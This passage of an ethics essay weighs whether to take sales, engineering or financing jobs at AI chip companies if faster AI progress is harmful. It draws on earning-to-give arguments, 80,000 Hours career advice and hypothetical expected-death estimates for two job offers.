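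Customers may buy partly to get the engineer's help, though the engineer isn't strictly a salesperson. An engineer can add useful compute without any new wafers. Getting 1% more from OpenAI's chips is like adding about 17,000 H100-equivalents without taking them from anyone else. Huang told Patel that the number of engineers Nvidia assigned to AI companies was "insane". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls him an unreliable narrator who was promoting his own business, so the typical speed-up may well be smaller than Huang claims. Some of the speed-up would have happened anyway, because developers have good engineers of their own.

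Negotiators and executives can affect how many factories exist. Huang said he persuaded the heads of supplier companies, such as the memory maker Micron, to invest by explaining how large the AI industry would become. He also claimed that no shortage in the supply chain lasts more than two or three years once manufacturers see the demand. Persuasion was harder than this suggests for TSMC's customers, who took months to convince C.C. Wei.

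The executive's figure assumes that Nvidia supplies two-thirds of frontier developers' new chips and that the developers replace 70% of the chips they lose. An executive can also choose among developers, or favour large data centres that are easy to inspect. But if an executive turned away the best customers for long, the board could appoint somebody who wouldn't.

### Donating part of the salary

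MacAskill discussed replaceability mainly to defend taking a well-paid job in order to give money away. If Sophie turned down a job in finance, somebody else would do the work but would probably donate very little. Almost all of her donations are therefore money that would not otherwise have been given.

He extends the argument to "morally controversial" jobs, such as engineering for a petrochemical company, but not to "reprehensible" ones such as contract killing. If Sophie causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off and the people her donations help are better off. Even when a job causes extra harm, he thinks it can be the better choice if she doesn't intend the harm and her donations do much more good. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews.

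A salesperson can't easily meet the condition of doing no more harm than her replacement would. Companies hire the candidate they expect to sell the most, and the more she outsells the replacement, the more extra harm she does. She could deliberately sell less, as Schindler deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, but she would be deceiving her employer and would lose some of the commission she meant to give away. So the case for taking the job to donate depends on the donations doing much more good than the extra sales do harm.

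The donations may also stop. MacAskill warns that people in such jobs can burn out or gradually adopt their wealthy colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests publicly pledging to donate, or even signing a legally binding deed.

### Expertise and influence

Governments that want to track or limit AI chips need people who understand them, and these people are scarce. As of mid-2023, 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* counted the equivalent of roughly 13 to 32 people working full-time on AI hardware out of concern about catastrophic risks. It says jobs at companies like Nvidia are valuable mainly for the skills and contacts they provide, and warns that such work "could unintentionally speed up AI progress".

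Sales prepares someone for policy work less well than engineering does, since 80,000 Hours mostly recommends expertise in chip design, security and manufacturing. But a salesperson learns how contracts work, who resells chips, and what a suspicious order looks like, which could help an agency enforcing export controls. An applicant who gives this as a reason for taking a sales job should be able to name the policy job and a date for moving to it, because the plan is otherwise easy to postpone.

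Salespeople could also do some good by screening customers. They are often the first to meet a new buyer, so they can ask who will use the chips and where, and report answers that don't make sense. The smuggling charges against Supermicro employees suggest that the honesty of individual staff matters. A careful salesperson might do more to keep chips from smugglers than to change the pace of frontier AI, because a frontier developer like OpenAI would pass these checks.

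Salespeople have less influence over security terms, because lawyers and executives write them. During a shortage, a company could require customers to protect their data centres well, and many would agree in order to keep their place in the queue. A salesperson can suggest such terms and refuse to help customers get around them, but commissions reward closing deals quickly.

### Pay and colleagues

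High pay can make a job hard to leave. 80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) that some employees stay longer than they think they should, partly because companies pay more to those who stay. A salesperson whose shares rise with every large AI deal also has a financial reason to believe that the deals are harmless. But someone who saves much of a high salary can afford to quit. 80,000 Hours recommends saving more than usual, or giving away everything above a set amount.

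Colleagues can also change a person's mind, because they chose to work at the company and most of them will think well of it. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells frontier developers' employees who hope to influence their companies that they "are deluded" and should quit. Her warning applies at least as well to sales work, because salespeople have to repeat the optimistic case to customers every day.

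But somebody who joins a cloud company may have good reasons to worry less after seeing how customers use its machines. 80,000 Hours accepts this and advises employees to keep friends outside the company and stay in touch with people who take the risks seriously. It would also help to write down, before starting, what evidence would justify staying or leaving.

### Published advice

80,000 Hours comes closest to giving advice on these jobs. It recommends avoiding sales, marketing, fundraising and most research jobs at frontier developers, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". It adds in a footnote that many of the same considerations apply to Amazon and to hardware companies such as Nvidia.

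The advice needs some adjustment for a chip company. 80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that frontier developers are short of talent, so another good employee means more work gets done. That is plausible for researchers, but a company with a sold-out chip is short of wafers and memory, and another good account manager doesn't increase the supply of either. The original reasoning applies much better to engineers and negotiators.

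80,000 Hours also publishes an anonymous adviser's argument for taking a job that advances AI in order to learn. The adviser argues that because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in 2021, one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the total, while the experience could help safety work much more. But 1/6,000 is only an average, and even a small share of a very large harm can be serious. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical jobs, but it doesn't reject them completely.

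Critics disagree with 80,000 Hours in both directions. Some want it to stop advertising all jobs at OpenAI, including safety jobs. In one online discussion about which companies speed up AI, a commenter advised against supplying anything AI needs, including hardware, unless refusing would leave the person much worse off. Another ranked work on AI chips as less harmful than research at frontier developers. A third replied that companies will hire somebody anyway, so it is better if that person worries about safety. This argument supports taking engineering jobs more than sales jobs, because an engineer might notice that a model is dangerous, while a salesperson may never see the model.

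### Two job offers

Suppose that Ruth and Omar both have job offers and that faster progress is harmful. As in the earlier example, advanced AI arrives in two years, and delaying it by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

Ruth is a hypothetical account manager for a sold-out chip. She closes one deal for 61,000 H100-equivalents, 95% of which her replacement would have sold, and gives $100,000 to AI safety research. Her 17 minutes shrink to about 2.5 minutes after two years. On these assumptions, that means about 390 expected deaths, minus about 30 lives saved by getting AI's benefits sooner.

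Omar would negotiate financing for a neocloud whose main tenant is a frontier developer. He would arrange a loan guarantee for a data centre of the same size that nobody else would finance. Someone else in his job would have only a 50% chance of arranging it. The new demand leads to more chips two years later, and his share of the effect is 4.5 hours. That comes to about 42,000 expected deaths, minus about 3,200 lives saved. He would be paid partly in shares and doesn't plan to donate.

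For Glover and Kagan, Ruth's choice depends mainly on her donation, which has to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 23 million to make up for the harm. If the benefits of research grow in proportion to spending, the donation will do this as long as $23 billion of similar research would cut the risk by at least one percentage point. Nobody knows whether it would, but someone who thinks safety research is badly underfunded could reasonably believe so. Without the donation, Glover and Kagan should tell Ruth to decline unless she has some other strong reason to accept. Omar should decline. Even if he also donated $100,000, his donation would have to do over 100 times as much good per dollar as Ruth's needs to.

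By Parfit's test, Ruth's job may be wrong no matter how small her own effect is, unless she would stop selling if the others did. Omar's job is wrong because of its own effect, whatever other negotiators do.

If Ruth is deeply committed to opposing frontier AI, then on Williams's argument she could refuse the job even if her donation would do more good than harm. MacAskill replies that Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx, and few would accuse him of lacking integrity. If Ruth's underlying commitment is to preventing a catastrophe, the job might serve it, provided she is right about the donation. Omar worries about AI only mildly, so Williams's argument gives him little reason to decline, but the harm the job would do does give him a reason.

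By Kutz's standard, Ruth is accountable if she means to do her part in the developer's project, but she may only mean to sell chips. Omar wants the data centre to succeed and will profit if it does, so he is a participant even if someone else could have arranged the guarantee. Lepora and Goodin would blame Ruth a little, because she contributes knowingly but isn't central. They would blame Omar much more, because the data centre depends on his work and he shares the developer's interest in its success.

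Omar should therefore turn the job down on almost any of these views, while people can reasonably disagree about Ruth. But if a year's delay would reduce the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points, the consequences favour taking either job, and Omar's does more good than Ruth's.

Ruth should also reconsider if the shortage ends. In the earlier elasticity example, with plenty of idle chips, each chip sold put 0.91 extra chips in use. If all those extra chips went to frontier developers, her share of the same deal would be about 4 hours instead of 17 minutes, and her donation would have to do roughly 15 times as much good to make up for it.
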